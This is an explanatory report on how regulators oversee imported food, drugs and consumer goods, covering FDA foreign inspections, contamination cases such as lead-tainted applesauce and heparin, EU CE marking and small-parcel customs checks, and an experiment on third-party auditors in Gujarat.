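Port staff cannot tell whether a foreign plant cleans its equipment, tests properly for salmonella or has rats (Undark, 2025). The FDA has to visit the plant to find out, and it rarely does.

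The Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011 told the FDA to inspect 600 foreign food facilities in the first year and to double the number annually, up to 19,200. The agency has never come close to that target. It averaged 917 inspections a year between fiscal years 2018 and 2023, about 5% of the target, according to *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The annual number ranged from 64 in 2021, during the pandemic, to 1,727 in 2019.

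Inspections recovered afterwards but fell by 17%, to 1,140, in fiscal year 2025, according to Perrone (2026), *The agency just can't achieve what is required*. At that rate the average foreign facility would be inspected about once every 110 years. The FDA chooses riskier plants first, so it visits some far more often and will probably never visit many others. By law, American plants should be inspected every three or five years, although the agency has missed those targets too.

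FDA officials reasonably call the target of 19,200 foreign inspections a year unrealistic. At $38,700 each, they would cost about $740 million a year. But the agency has not adopted a better target. Its own 2023 analysis found that the best number, given its other controls, would be 4,695 a year, which would cost about $180 million. Officials told GAO that they lacked the staff for that many, did not send the analysis to Congress and do not use the number in planning. By June 2026 the FDA had set up another group to work out how many inspections it needs, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2025), a web page that GAO keeps up to date.

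The FDA also usually tells foreign plants when inspectors are coming, because a wasted trip abroad is expensive, while American plants get no notice. Leaman counts produce-safety violations in 4.3% of foreign inspections between 2018 and 2024, compared with 6.0% of domestic ones. Advance notice could explain that gap, but so could differences in which plants inspectors visited. The domestic figures also leave out many inspections by states. In May 2025 the FDA said it would make more unannounced visits abroad.

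The 2026 outbreak of cyclospora, a parasite that causes diarrhoea, shows what happens when both kinds of inspection are sparse. The FDA linked it to iceberg lettuce from a Taylor Farms site in Guanajuato, Mexico. In July the agency reported finding the parasite in lettuce sampled at the border, then had to retract the result. Inspectors reached the farm in mid-August, about a month after the recall and seven years after their last visit. The FDA remains confident that the farm was the source, but Mexican authorities say they found no positive samples there. Conditions on a farm can change a lot in a month, so finding nothing on a late visit is weak evidence either way.

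### Making importers check

The FDA can't visit most suppliers but can reach importers, so the 2011 law shifted much of the work to them. A rule issued in November 2015 requires importers to run a Foreign Supplier Verification Program. An importer must identify the likely hazards in each food, assess the supplier's past performance and decide how to check the supplier, for instance by auditing the plant, testing samples or reviewing records. It must also act if the supplier falls short. Importers that bring in less than $1 million of food a year can mostly rely on written assurances from their suppliers.

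In the deterrence formula, this puts the loss on a company with American assets and customers. It should also raise the detection rate, because an importer, unlike a border inspector, can inspect a supplier's process. Both effects depend on the FDA checking the importers.

Leaman reports that the FDA cited 4,203 companies between mid-2017 and May 2025 for having no verification program at all, including 443 in 2024. The agency's list of importers had about 26,660 companies in the second quarter of 2025, but the two figures do not give a rate of non-compliance, because companies join and leave the list and the FDA does not choose whom to inspect at random. Still, 443 citations in one year, so long after the rule took effect, suggest that many importers either don't know about it or don't expect to be caught.

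Western Growers, a trade association whose American members compete with imported produce, argues in Leaman's paper, *A Call for Stronger FDA Enforcement of Imported Produce at the Border*, that the program is failing. It notes that 81 of the FDA's 361 food-related warning letters from 2020 to 2025 went to importers, but that is just as consistent with the FDA enforcing the rule more actively. The agency also has an import alert for food brought in by importers that break the rule, a much stronger penalty than a letter.

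The law also lets importers with clean records and certified suppliers pay a fee to get their food through the border faster, with fewer examinations. Only seven companies have joined. Because the FDA examines about 1% of lines, a promise of fewer examinations is probably not worth much. The Paris MoU can offer good ships a more valuable reward because it inspects so many of them.

The FDA has completed 41 of the 46 main tasks the law gave it, according to GAO's *Food Safety* (2026). One unfinished task is a system for tracing food through the supply chain, which the agency expects to complete by July 2028. GAO also found that the FDA had not assessed whether its rules reduce illness. The agency tracks whether companies comply, such as by having a written safety plan, and most do. An attempt to measure results began in 2016 but was never finished, and in March 2025 the government cut key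 staff from the office meant to take it over.

Companies had to comply with the law at different times, so such a study could compare illnesses linked to the early and late groups. But researchers would need to know which supplier each illness came from, and investigators often can't trace food that far.

### Lead in the applesauce

In autumn 2023, North Carolina health officials investigating high blood lead levels in several children found that all of them had eaten WanaBana apple cinnamon pouches, which came from Ecuador. Two grocery chains sold the same product under their own brands, and all three brands were recalled. Officials eventually identified 566 children in 44 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico with raised blood lead after eating the pouches. Some samples had 200 times as much lead as the rules allow.

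The lead came from the cinnamon. The unprocessed sticks came from Sri Lanka, and Ecuadorian officials found no lead in them, according to an FDA update republished by Food Poison Journal. A processor in Ecuador, Carlos Aguilera, ground them and sent the powder to Negasmart, which sold it to Austrofoods, the maker of the pouches. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the FDA believes the lead entered during the grinding.

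The motive was probably money. Lead makes food heavier (Food Safety News, *Officials in Ecuador continue investigation into lead-tainted applesauce shipped to U.S*, 2023), and the FDA told Manufacturing Dive it was exploring whether someone had adulterated the cinnamon for profit.

Almost any laboratory test for heavy metals would have detected lead at 200 times the limit. But a field examination of sealed pouches would have found nothing, and border staff had no particular reason to send applesauce to a laboratory. The failure was therefore in the coverage of laboratory testing.

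The FDA could block Austrofoods, which shipped to the United States, but it had little power over Negasmart or Carlos Aguilera, because other companies processed their products further before export. It had to rely on Ecuadorian officials to investigate those two suppliers. The supplier verification rule has the same limit. It defines the foreign supplier as the last company to process the food in any significant way, so the importer had to verify Austrofoods but not the grinder.

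American rules required Austrofoods to control hazards in its ingredients. But those rules focus on known hazards and work less well against deliberate adulteration by a supplier further up the chain, according to Penn State Food Safety's *Update on Lead in Cinnamon Apple Sauce* (2023). The FDA's separate rule on intentional adulteration covers attempts to cause mass harm, such as terrorism, but not fraud.

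Under the deterrence formula, the grinder's expected loss from American enforcement was close to zero, so heavier penalties on Austrofoods would have influenced the grinder only if they led Austrofoods to test its cinnamon or choose its suppliers more carefully. The EU's stricter layers of control would probably not have helped either, since they apply to animal products and the pouches contained none.

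American authorities have since relied more on testing food already on sale. Laboratories in several states have sampled ground cinnamon from shop shelves, and their results contributed to a public warning that the FDA updated in July 2024, according to the FDA's *Post-Incident Response Activities*. The agency also says it is targeting its import screening better.

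## Why do drug regulators inspect factories abroad?

Drug regulators inspect foreign factories because tests on finished medicines miss many faults, including ones nobody has thought to look for. The FDA makes about one inspection a year for every five foreign plants that produce medicines for Americans, a far higher rate than for food. But it has usually given those plants weeks of notice, and has let some banned factories keep exporting drugs that were in short supply.

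### Why testing the tablets is not enough

Patients cannot tell by taste, smell or sight whether a tablet is safe or will work. A laboratory can, but only for the tablets it tests, and testing destroys them. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* gives the example of a manufacturer that tests 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If 200 tablets in that batch contain a dangerous dose, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of including one of them.

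Faults are often unevenly spread through a batch as well as rare. If powder clumps in a mixing machine, all the bad tablets may come from a few minutes of production, and a sample from the end of the run will contain none. A test also detects only what chemists designed it to detect, so one that measures the amount of active ingredient may not reveal a poison that nobody expected.

Regulators therefore also require manufacturers to control how they make each drug by following minimum rules called good manufacturing practice. Manufacturers must use suitable raw materials, maintain and calibrate their equipment, train their staff, run reliable laboratories and investigate anything that goes wrong. Regulators let each company choose its methods but expect it to keep them up to date.

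American law treats a drug as "adulterated" if its maker broke manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the drug. Inspectors therefore need to show only that a plant is badly run, which is much easier than finding the bad tablets. But a violation is weak evidence that any particular tablet is defective, and the FDA usually advises patients to keep taking medicines from a plant that has failed inspection.

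### Heparin: a fake that passed the test

Manufacturers extract heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, mainly from pig intestines, and its chemical structure varies even between animals of the same species. *Tools for the Quality Control of Pharmaceutical Heparin* (Devlin, Mycroft-West and colleagues, 2019) explains that the official standards therefore judged heparin mainly by its effect. Laboratories measured how strongly a sample delayed clotting, on the assumption that anything mixed into the heparin would weaken it.

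That assumption failed in 2007 and 2008, when some patients given heparin had sudden reactions resembling a severe allergy. Someone had mixed the heparin with oversulfated chondroitin sulfate (OSCS), a cheap substance chemically altered to resemble heparin. OSCS also delays clotting, so the mixture passed the test.

The adulterated ingredient in the heparin came from China. *Heparins Sourced From Bovine and Porcine Mucosa Gain Exclusive Monographs* lists 81 deaths and 785 reports of serious reactions, while Devlin and colleagues put the deaths in North America alone at more than 100. In *Contaminated Heparin and Outcomes after Cardiac Surgery* (2014), Kaiser, Ben Abdallah and colleagues think millions of American patients probably received contaminated heparin. If so, fewer than one in a thousand had a reported serious reaction, so any one hospital would have found it hard to notice the problem.

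Several laboratories jointly identified OSCS. They used nuclear magnetic resonance, which reveals a molecule's structure from its response to a magnetic field, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates molecules by how they move through a thin tube in an electric field. OSCS moves differently from heparin because it carries more sulphate groups. The two tests can detect OSCS at about 0.5% and 1% of a sample, respectively. The body that sets American drug standards made both mandatory in 2008. It later replaced electrophoresis with a more reliable separation method, and the clotting test with assays more specific to heparin.

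The new tests work well against OSCS, but Devlin and colleagues warn that they may protect less well against a different adulterant. Inspecting the process might have helped, but the FDA had not inspected the Chinese plant that supplied the main American seller, because the agency had confused that plant with another that had a similar name.

Even so, an inspection of that plant might have found nothing. *Crude Heparin Preparations Unveil the Presence of Structurally Diverse Oversulfated Contaminants* reports similar contaminants in raw heparin and concludes that someone adds them on purpose in the first steps of production. An inspector would have had to follow the supply chain back to those steps, as with the cinnamon in the applesauce pouches. In July 2026 the FDA proposed a rule to close a loophole that keeps it from knowing about some foreign makers of raw drug materials, according to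 *FDA moves to expose hidden foreign drug factories* (Hagstrom and Mizell, 2026).

### Valsartan: an impurity nobody was testing for

The heparin case involved fraud, but a factory can also contaminate a drug by accident. In June 2018 a customer of the Chinese manufacturer Zhejiang Huahai found an unexplained signal while testing the company's valsartan, a blood pressure drug, for leftover solvents. The signal came from NDMA, a chemical that probably causes cancer in humans. Companies in many countries then recalled their valsartan.

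Huahai had changed its production process several years earlier, and the new combination of chemicals created small amounts of NDMA. No standard called for testing valsartan for NDMA, so contaminated batches passed all the required tests.

Patients' reports would not have revealed the problem either, because the increase in cancer was too small for doctors to notice. The FDA estimated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of the affected valsartan every day for four years, about one more of them would develop cancer over their lifetimes.

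Factory inspection did only slightly better. An FDA inspector visited the plant in May 2017 and criticised how it documented impurities, but the NDMA went unnoticed for another year. An inspection can show that a company ignores odd results, which is a warning of faults the inspector cannot identify, but this protects people only if the regulator makes the company explain those results. Since 2018 regulators have asked manufacturers to work out whether their processes could create NDMA or similar chemicals. Manufacturers can do this better than a border laboratory because they know which chemicals they use.

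### Cough syrups: a known poison and no test

In 2022 and 2023, contaminated medicines killed children in The Gambia, Indonesia and Uzbekistan. The World Health Organization counted more than 300 deaths. FDA's *Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality* attributes the deaths to diethylene glycol and ethylene glycol, toxic industrial solvents that sometimes replace safe ones in medicines, by mistake or because they are cheaper.

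Diethylene glycol killed about 100 Americans in 1937, and laboratories have long known how to detect it. The manufacturers could have tested each container of solvent before using it, as the FDA recommends, instead of trusting the supplier's certificate.

The syrups in The Gambia and Uzbekistan came from India, while Indonesia's came from local companies. The Gambia had no laboratory that could test medicines, so it depended entirely on India's oversight, which failed.

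India has since tightened its controls. It suspended the licences of more than a dozen manufacturers, and since June 2023 it has required syrup makers to get a certificate from a government-approved laboratory before exporting, according to Deccan Herald's *US FDA uncovers failures in Indian pharma factories*. The requirement does not cover syrup sold in India, where at least 20 children died in autumn 2025 after taking a contaminated syrup made in the country.

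In 2025 the FDA tested more than 160 cough, cold and allergy products on sale in the United States, and none exceeded the safety limit for either solvent. That rules out widespread contamination but not rare contamination. If 1% of products were contaminated, a random sample of 160 would include none of them about one time in five.

Ordinary product testing on arrival would probably have been enough in only one of the three cases, the cough syrups. The hazard was known, and the contaminant is mixed evenly through the bottle, so testing a single bottle can detect it. Testing for NDMA or OSCS would also have worked, but only after someone knew to look for them.

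### How often the FDA visits

The FDA's catalogue lists 5,953 sites that make medicines for the American market, 2,578 of them abroad. In the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the agency carried out 546 quality inspections abroad and 702 at home. At that rate, it would inspect a foreign drug plant about once every five years on average, compared with about once every 110 years for a foreign food plant.

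The FDA chooses plants by risk, so it visits some much more often than others. It inspected 34% of Indian sites and 28% of Chinese sites in fiscal year 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *Somewhere in Time*. The table shows the share of 2025 inspections that found problems serious enough for regulatory action. The inspections include 61 by foreign regulators whose work the FDA accepts.

| Place | Inspections | Serious problems |
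|---|---|---|
| United States | 702 | 21.6% |
| India | 207 | 17.9% |
| Europe | 103 | 10.7% |
| China | 163 | 8.0% |

American plants look the worst on these figures, which is probably misleading. In 2019 the FDA told Congress that 93% of inspections in the United States had acceptable results, compared with 90% in China and 83% in India. American plants are unlikely to have become three times as bad in six years. The 2025 figures are the first to include makers of medical gases, which make up half of all American sites, and the FDA may also have chosen riskier plants to visit. Like detention rates for ships, these shares depend heavily on what inspectors choose to inspect.

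Some evidence suggests that the frequency of inspections matters. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that a study of FDA drug inspections from 2012 to 2022, led by the economist Emily Cuddy, found that compliance tended to be worse the longer a plant had gone without an inspection. Plants may well let standards slip when nobody inspects them. However, the pandemic caused many of the longest gaps, and for part of that period the FDA mostly visited plants it already suspected, which alone would produce worse results after longer gaps.

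The FDA does not have enough experienced inspectors to visit foreign plants much more often. Between October 2021 and June 2024 it hired 105 drug inspectors for its main pool of about 230 posts and lost as many, according to GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). Four of the seven posts in its India office were vacant, as were seven of the nine in China. About a third of its inspectors lacked the experience to inspect a foreign plant independently, according to MPR News' *FDA layoffs could compromise safety of medications made at foreign factories* (2025). By March 2026 the agency had 200 drug inspectors and planned to hire 45 more, according to Eglovitch (2026).

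Travel is one of the main reasons inspectors leave the FDA. Sending them abroad less would help the agency keep them, but it would also mean fewer foreign inspections.

Instead of visiting a plant, the FDA can also ask it to send its records, but this works only if the company cooperates and is honest. RAPS's *FDA warns Chinese API manufacturers for refusing records requests, quality oversight* reports that the agency recently sent warning letters to two Chinese ingredient makers that had refused.

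### Announced and surprise visits

Foreign drug plants, like foreign food plants, have usually had notice of an inspection. Drug plants have had up to 12 weeks, according to Cooley's *FDA Expands Unannounced Inspections at Foreign Manufacturing Facilities* (2025). In *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (2025), the FDA official Ivy Sweeney says inspectors give notice because they need visas and access to the site, and want the right records and staff to be there when they arrive. But 12 weeks is long enough to clean a dirty plant or rewrite its records.

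The FDA first tried surprise visits in India in a pilot that began in January 2014. Newsweek (2019) reports that the organisers booked inspectors' travel through the American embassy because staff in the FDA's India office had been leaking plans to the industry. The first visit was to a plant owned by Ranbaxy, which had been responsible for glass fragments in millions of tablets of a cholesterol drug. The FDA ended the pilot in 2015.

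A second pilot, which began in India and China in March 2022, should give better evidence. The FDA planned about 250 surprise inspections and about 250 announced ones to compare the results. A visit counts as a surprise if the plant gets 72 hours' notice or less. By May 2024 the agency had started 110 surprise visits, 94 of them in India. On one early visit, inspectors found that the plant had gone out of business.

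Surprise visits also use more staff. For safety, the FDA sends two inspectors on each one in the pilot, whereas most foreign inspections used to need only one, so the same staff can make about half as many visits. Under the deterrence formula, halving the number of visits weakens deterrence unless surprise at least doubles the chance of finding a serious fault. It might, especially where companies falsify records, but the FDA has not published a comparison that would show whether it does.

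The FDA has gone ahead with the expansion of surprise inspections that it announced in May 2025. Miller and Zeta report in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise* that the share of its India office's inspections that were surprise visits rose from 47% in fiscal year 2025 to 87% in the first part of 2026. In China the share rose from 19% to 61%.

The change is smaller than these percentages suggest, at least in India. The India office made 139 inspections in 2025 and 76 in the part of 2026 that the figures cover. That works out at about 65 surprise visits in each period, so the share rose mainly because there were fewer announced visits. In China, surprise visits roughly doubled, from about 36 to 70.

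Chinese plants might have done so well in the 2025 results because they faced far fewer surprise visits than Indian ones. Two countries are too few to test this explanation, but if it is right, serious findings in China should now rise.

### Import bans and drug shortages

The FDA can bar a badly run drug factory from the American market with an import alert, as it does with food companies. In fiscal year 2024 it added 75 sites to import alerts because of poor drug quality, according to *FDA Report on the State of Pharmaceutical Quality*. For a factory built to supply Americans, a ban is a much larger loss than a rejected shipment. It lasts until the factory has fixed its faults, which gives the owner a reason to fix them quickly.

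However, the FDA has let some banned factories keep sending certain drugs. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2025 that it had done so for more than 20 factories since 2013, nearly all of them in India. The exemptions covered at least 150 drugs or ingredients, including antibiotics and chemotherapy treatments. Inspectors had found problems such as mould, dirty water and fraudulent testing at these factories. The agency first mentioned the practice to Congress in 2024, in a footnote, ProPublica reports.

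One of the factories is Sun Pharma's plant in Halol, India. The FDA banned imports from it in late 2022 but exempted more than a dozen of its drugs. When inspectors returned, they found dirty equipment and impurities in injectable drugs, and the FDA kept both the ban and the exemptions, according to ProPublica.

The FDA made these exemptions to prevent shortages, which can also kill patients. A cancer patient may be better off with a drug from a badly run factory than with no drug. But the exemptions weaken deterrence most at factories whose drugs few others make, because those factories can expect to keep selling even if they fail an inspection. ProPublica found that the FDA did not regularly test the exempted drugs. Testing would have helped somewhat, though dirty equipment and fake records tend to cause the uneven, unexpected faults that testing misses.

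Stricter enforcement may cause fewer shortages than regulators have feared. Koon (2025), in *Unfavorable FDA inspection outcomes associated with fewer future drug shortages*, describes a study by Iris Wang and Gopesh Anand that contradicts a 2016 GAO report. They found that bad inspection results were associated with fewer later shortages, perhaps because factories made repairs before something broke down. This is a good argument for acting early on small faults, but a weaker one against exemptions from import bans, because a ban cuts off supply at once and most bad inspection results do not.

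### Are generic drugs from India riskier?

Generic drugs are cheaper copies of brand-name medicines. Noh, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Are All Generic Drugs Created Equal?*, tested whether the place of manufacture affects their safety. Drug companies treat the location of their factories as a trade secret, so the researchers worked it out from a dataset of drug labels. According to The Medical Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*, they compared 1,284 generics from emerging economies, 93% of them Indian, with 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, mostly the United States. Matched drugs had the same active ingredient and form, and patients took them in the same way.

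The researchers then counted reports to the FDA of hospitalisation, disability or death among patients taking each drug. The Indian generics had 54% more of these reports than the matched American ones, according to ScienceAlert. This fits the idea that weaker oversight leads to worse drugs.

But the study does not show that the drugs caused the harm. Doctors and patients report events without having to prove the cause, and the number of reports depends on how many people take a drug, so the result depends on how well the study adjusted for sales. The 54% is a relative difference, so the risk could be low for both groups. The study compares drugs by where companies make the finished product, but a tablet made in Ohio may contain an active ingredient from India or China, which would tend to hide a difference in ingredient quality. Given these limits, the true gap could be larger or smaller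 than 54%.

The study cannot separate the effect of inspections from that of price. IBJ's *Study co-authored by IU researcher* reports that the problem was worse for older generics. Older drugs tend to be cheaper, which gives manufacturers more reason to cut costs. John Gray, one of the researchers, stresses that India has good manufacturers and the United States has bad ones. He also calls for better regulatory oversight, which seems reasonable even if price explains much of the gap, because cost-cutting is harder to hide from frequent, unannounced inspectors.

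### Relying on European inspectors

The FDA does not need to visit every plant if it trusts the local regulator. Under a mutual recognition agreement, two regulators accept each other's factory inspections instead of repeating them. A 2012 law lets the FDA make such agreements with regulators whose inspections it judges to meet American requirements. Agreements have been in force with the EU since 2017, the United Kingdom since 2021 and Switzerland since 2023.

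These agreements resemble the equivalence system for imported meat but are narrower. The FDA relies on European regulators to check factories, but it still decides for itself whether to approve each new drug.

The FDA recognised 393 inspections by foreign regulators in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report on Inspections of Establishments*. This seems to save it a lot of work. Its own inspections in Germany fell 71%, from 69 in 2019 to 20 in 2023, while those in India fell 30%. The pandemic and the shortage of inspectors affected inspections in both countries, so the agreement to recognise German inspections probably explains much of the difference.

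In principle, the saved time should go to plants in countries whose regulators the FDA trusts less. European regulators also inspect factories in India and China, and since 2020 the FDA has been willing to use those reports. That would let several importing countries share inspections of the same factories, much as ports in the Paris MoU share ship inspections. But all 393 inspections the FDA recognised in 2025 were in the EU or the United Kingdom.

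## Can certificates stand in for oversight where a product is made?

A government that cannot send inspectors to every foreign factory can require producers to show that their goods meet its rules. This is called conformity assessment, and it usually ends in a certificate or a mark on the product. Certificates can replace part of a regulator's work, but only if the body issuing them has a reason to be honest and someone occasionally checks its work. The EU relies on certificates for most manufactured imports, yet in 2025 its customs officers inspected only about one imported item in 15,000.

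### What the CE mark means

Conformity assessment varies in how far it relies on the maker's word. In the weakest form, the maker checks its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. A stricter form requires an outside laboratory to test a specimen. Certification is stricter still, because an approved private body also audits the factory's quality system and returns regularly. The EU calls these bodies "notified bodies", because national governments vet them and then notify the European Commission.

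Products at every level carry the same CE mark. According to a European Union brochure, the mark means the manufacturer has verified that the product meets the requirements or, where the law demands it, has had a notified body examine it. It does not mean that the product comes from Europe or that any public authority has approved it.

The maker of a teddy bear usually assesses the toy and applies the CE mark itself. It can do this if it follows European safety standards that cover all the bear's hazards. The European Commission's *Manufacturers* explains that the maker must keep technical documentation detailed enough for an authority to judge the product. Where the standards leave gaps, an independent notified body must examine a specimen, but it does not monitor the bears the factory makes afterwards. The mark looks the same either way, so a parent cannot tell from it whether anyone independent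 examined a specimen.

Breast implants are in the highest risk class of medical devices, so a notified body must review their design and audit the manufacturer's quality system. The body's four-digit number appears beside the CE mark. The body's approval is much stronger evidence than the manufacturer's own signature, but it is mainly evidence about the design and the quality system. The individual implant that a surgeon uses may never have been tested in a laboratory.

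### Someone in Europe to hold responsible

A false declaration is risky for a company in Europe, because authorities can demand its documents and fine it. A factory in Shenzhen that sells directly to consumers in Lyon faces less risk. For goods from outside the EU, the importer traditionally vouches for compliance, according to FPS Economy, the Belgian economics ministry. But when someone orders a toy from abroad for their child, there is no commercial importer to do this.

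The EU has tried to close this gap with two laws. Since July 2021, Regulation 2019/1020 has barred many CE-marked products, including toys and electronics, from sale unless a business in the EU takes on certain duties for them. That business can be the manufacturer, an importer, an appointed representative or, failing those, the warehouse company that handles the orders. It must confirm that the declaration and technical file exist, hand over documents on request and help to remove dangerous goods. The General Product Safety Regulation, which took effect in December 2024, extended the requirement to most other consumer products. The AI Act similarly uses representatives for foreign AI providers.

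In the deterrence formula, these laws try to make L, the loss if caught, fall on someone within reach. But a foreign seller can hire a small firm that serves as the named representative for many sellers, and fining that firm may hardly hurt the seller.

Many sellers do not even name a representative. In 2026 national authorities checked nearly 1,700 online listings for childcare and gym products, and only 58% gave the manufacturer's details, the responsible person in the EU and the product's identification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026). Marketplaces did better, with the share that had registered with the EU's product safety portal and named a contact for authorities rising from 53% to 91% in a year. Those steps are easy for a few dozen large companies, while the listings come from a huge number of sellers.

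Customs and market surveillance authorities enforce these laws. Customs officers can hold goods at the border if the documents or markings are missing or the product looks dangerous. They then ask a market surveillance authority, which has four working days to object before customs must release the goods. Market surveillance authorities also check products already on sale. *Good Practice for Market Surveillance* (2025), from the Irish public body NMSO, describes their task under the 2019 regulation as ensuring that products comply and that the public interests behind the rules are protected.

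### One item in 15,000

Small parcels have overwhelmed the customs side of this system. Imports of items worth up to €150 rose from 4.6 billion in 2024 to almost 5.9 billion in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Goods bought online*. These items make up about 97% of imported parcels but only 2.1% of the value of imports, and their average price is below €9.

Il Sole 24 Ore's *EU customs* gives the main figures from the Commission's July 2026 report on product checks.

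| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Items imported | 1.5 billion | Nearly 6 billion |
| Items checked per million | 203 | 65 |
| Items refused per million | – | 9.7 |

Customs carried out 387,588 checks in 2025, holding the goods in 53% of cases and finally refusing them in 15%. The number of checks has been fairly steady, so coverage fell mainly because imports grew. The American FDA's coverage of food imports is 1%, about 150 times the customs rate.

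At this rate, screening stops almost nothing. Even if only 5% of imported items broke the rules, customs refused about one in 5,000 of those. Deterrence is also weak. If customs checks 65 items per million and never misses a defect, a seller who saves 10 cents an item by ignoring the rules would have to lose about €1,500 for each item caught before complying became cheaper.

Small parcels get even less attention than the average import. In 2024 customs found 1.2 non-compliant items per million small packages, compared with 13 per million for all imports, according to Agence Europe's *European customs overwhelmed by unprecedented influx of small, non-compliant parcels*. Small packages were 89% of imported items that year, which implies a rate above 100 per million for everything else. Checking one item of ordinary freight can also cover far more goods, because a single item can be a whole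 pallet of toys.

The report also found wide differences between national authorities (Pandiello 2026, *EU customs controls fail to keep pace with e-commerce surge, report shows*). Goods that enter one EU country can move freely to the others, so sellers can route parcels through the country with the least careful checks, as in the port-choice models for plant pests.

### What the failure rates measure

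When officials do open parcels, they often find products that break the rules. In spring 2025 customs authorities checked 20,000 toys and small electronic goods, and more than half fell short of EU standards. Laboratories tested a selection for safety and found 84% of those dangerous, according to the European Commission's *Large scale EU customs control action* (2026). EU Reporter's *Protein powder, sunglasses, moisturiser* (2026) gives the results of a second round that autumn, which covered 11,338 cosmetics, items of protective equipment and food supplements. Austrian authorities have run smaller checks, including one of cosmetics ordered from outside the EU (BAVG's *Consumer protection on the internet*) and a repeat check of food supplements (BAVG's *Consumer protection on the Internet*).

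| Check | Products | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| EU customs, April to June 2025 | 20,000 toys and small electronics | Over 50% |
| EU customs, October to December 2025 | Nearly 6,000 cosmetics | 65% |
| EU customs, October to December 2025 | Over 2,000 items of protective equipment | 60% |
| Austria, orders from outside the EU | 58 cosmetics | 64% |
| Austria, online retailers (repeat check) | 82 food supplements | 13% |
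| Austria, Austrian webshops | 63 cosmetics and food supplements | 60% |

Officials targeted these checks, as port inspectors do, so the results don't show that over half of all small parcels are illegal. In the EU campaigns, officials chose the product types and concentrated on a few marketplaces. For toys and electronics these were Shein, Temu, AliExpress and Amazon, according to Agence Europe's *EU market is still facing an upsurge in non-compliant small packages*. The choice of marketplaces probably matters little, since those four send over 90% of small parcels. The choice of products matters more, because a helmet or a face cream has to meet far more rules than a plain cotton T-shirt. The EU chemicals agency's *Report on the pilot project on cooperation with customs* gives a similar warning, noting that the project was not designed as a study of the market.

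The 84% is even easier to misread. If laboratories received only products that had already failed the first check, and the rest were safe, a little over 40% of the 20,000 would be dangerous. If officers sent the most suspicious ones, the share would be lower.

Products also failed for very different reasons. In the second EU round, many had missing labels or documents, and some contained banned ingredients. A missing warning can hurt someone, but a mislabelled cream is usually less dangerous than one containing a banned chemical.

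The last row of the table comes from AGES's *Cosmetic products and food supplements from Austrian webshops*. Inspectors objected to 38 of the 63 products, nearly the same rate as for cosmetics ordered from outside the EU. The samples are small and the mix of products differs, so this does not show that Austrian shops are as bad as foreign ones. But part of the problem may come from selling such products online, wherever the seller is.

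Customs could settle much of this by opening 1,000 randomly chosen parcels. That would give the failure rate to within about three percentage points and take a tiny fraction of the effort customs already spends on checks. Repeating the sample every year would show whether compliance was improving.

### Charges on parcels and duties for platforms

The EU's first response was to make small parcels more expensive. Since 1 July 2026 it has charged a €3 duty on each type of item in parcels worth up to €150, according to the European Commission's *Ensuring fairness and safety* (2026). It added a €2 handling fee on 1 November. Small-parcel imports have fallen by about 64% since July, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU's new levy on parcels kicks in* (2026), though officials warn against drawing firm conclusions yet. Euronews' *EU to impose €2 fee on all packages entering the bloc* (2026) reports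 a 60% drop over three months.

If the fall lasts and customs does the same number of checks, coverage would rise from 65 to about 170 per million, still below the 2022 level. Some of the goods that used to come in parcels may now be arriving in bulk at European warehouses, where customs and market surveillance can find them more easily. But the charges are the same for safe and unsafe goods, so, as in McAusland and Costello's model, they discourage trade without giving any one seller a reason to make its goods safer.

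The customs reform that EU ministers finally approved in September 2026 should be a stronger deterrent. It treats foreign online platforms as the importers of what they sell to EU customers and sets fines of up to 6% of a company's annual import value for the worst offences, according to The Brussels Times' *EU targets non-EU platforms with strict customs reforms and penalties overhaul* (2026). A platform that imports €5 billion of goods a year could therefore be fined up to €300 million. Platforms also have brands to protect and, unlike customs officers, can remove a seller from their sites within minutes.

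The benefit depends on authorities finding violations, and the tools for that will take years. A central customs database is due by 2028, according to Stieffatre's *2025 a record year for hazard alerts on products entering EU*, but it will not be mandatory for all traders until 2034, the Cyprus News Agency reports. Meanwhile, authorities can search online for products already flagged as unsafe. In 2025 an EU web crawler scanned over 1.6 million websites and found more than 20,800 offers of such products, according to Spielwarenmesse's *EU Commission's 2025 Safety Gate report*, so removing a product once evidently does not keep it off the market.

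### Who pays the auditor

Independent certifiers can check unreliable declarations, but they can be unreliable too. In most certification systems, including the EU's, the manufacturer chooses the certifier and pays its fee. A strict certifier may lose customers to a lenient one, much as the owner of the *San Marco* found a second classification society when the first withdrew its approval.

The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator. Heavily polluting plants had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one at a typical textile plant would have cost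 about 40,000. Some auditors apparently skipped some of the measurements.

The researchers randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
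- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements earned more (up to 52,500 rupees) than the least accurate ones (35,000).

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. False passes were 80% less common under the new system. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

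About six months after the last audits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the control group. This modest reduction came mostly from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations, so accurate reports put those plants at the greatest risk.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They argue that the changes depend on each other. Higher pay without repeat measurements, for example, would leave room for bribes.

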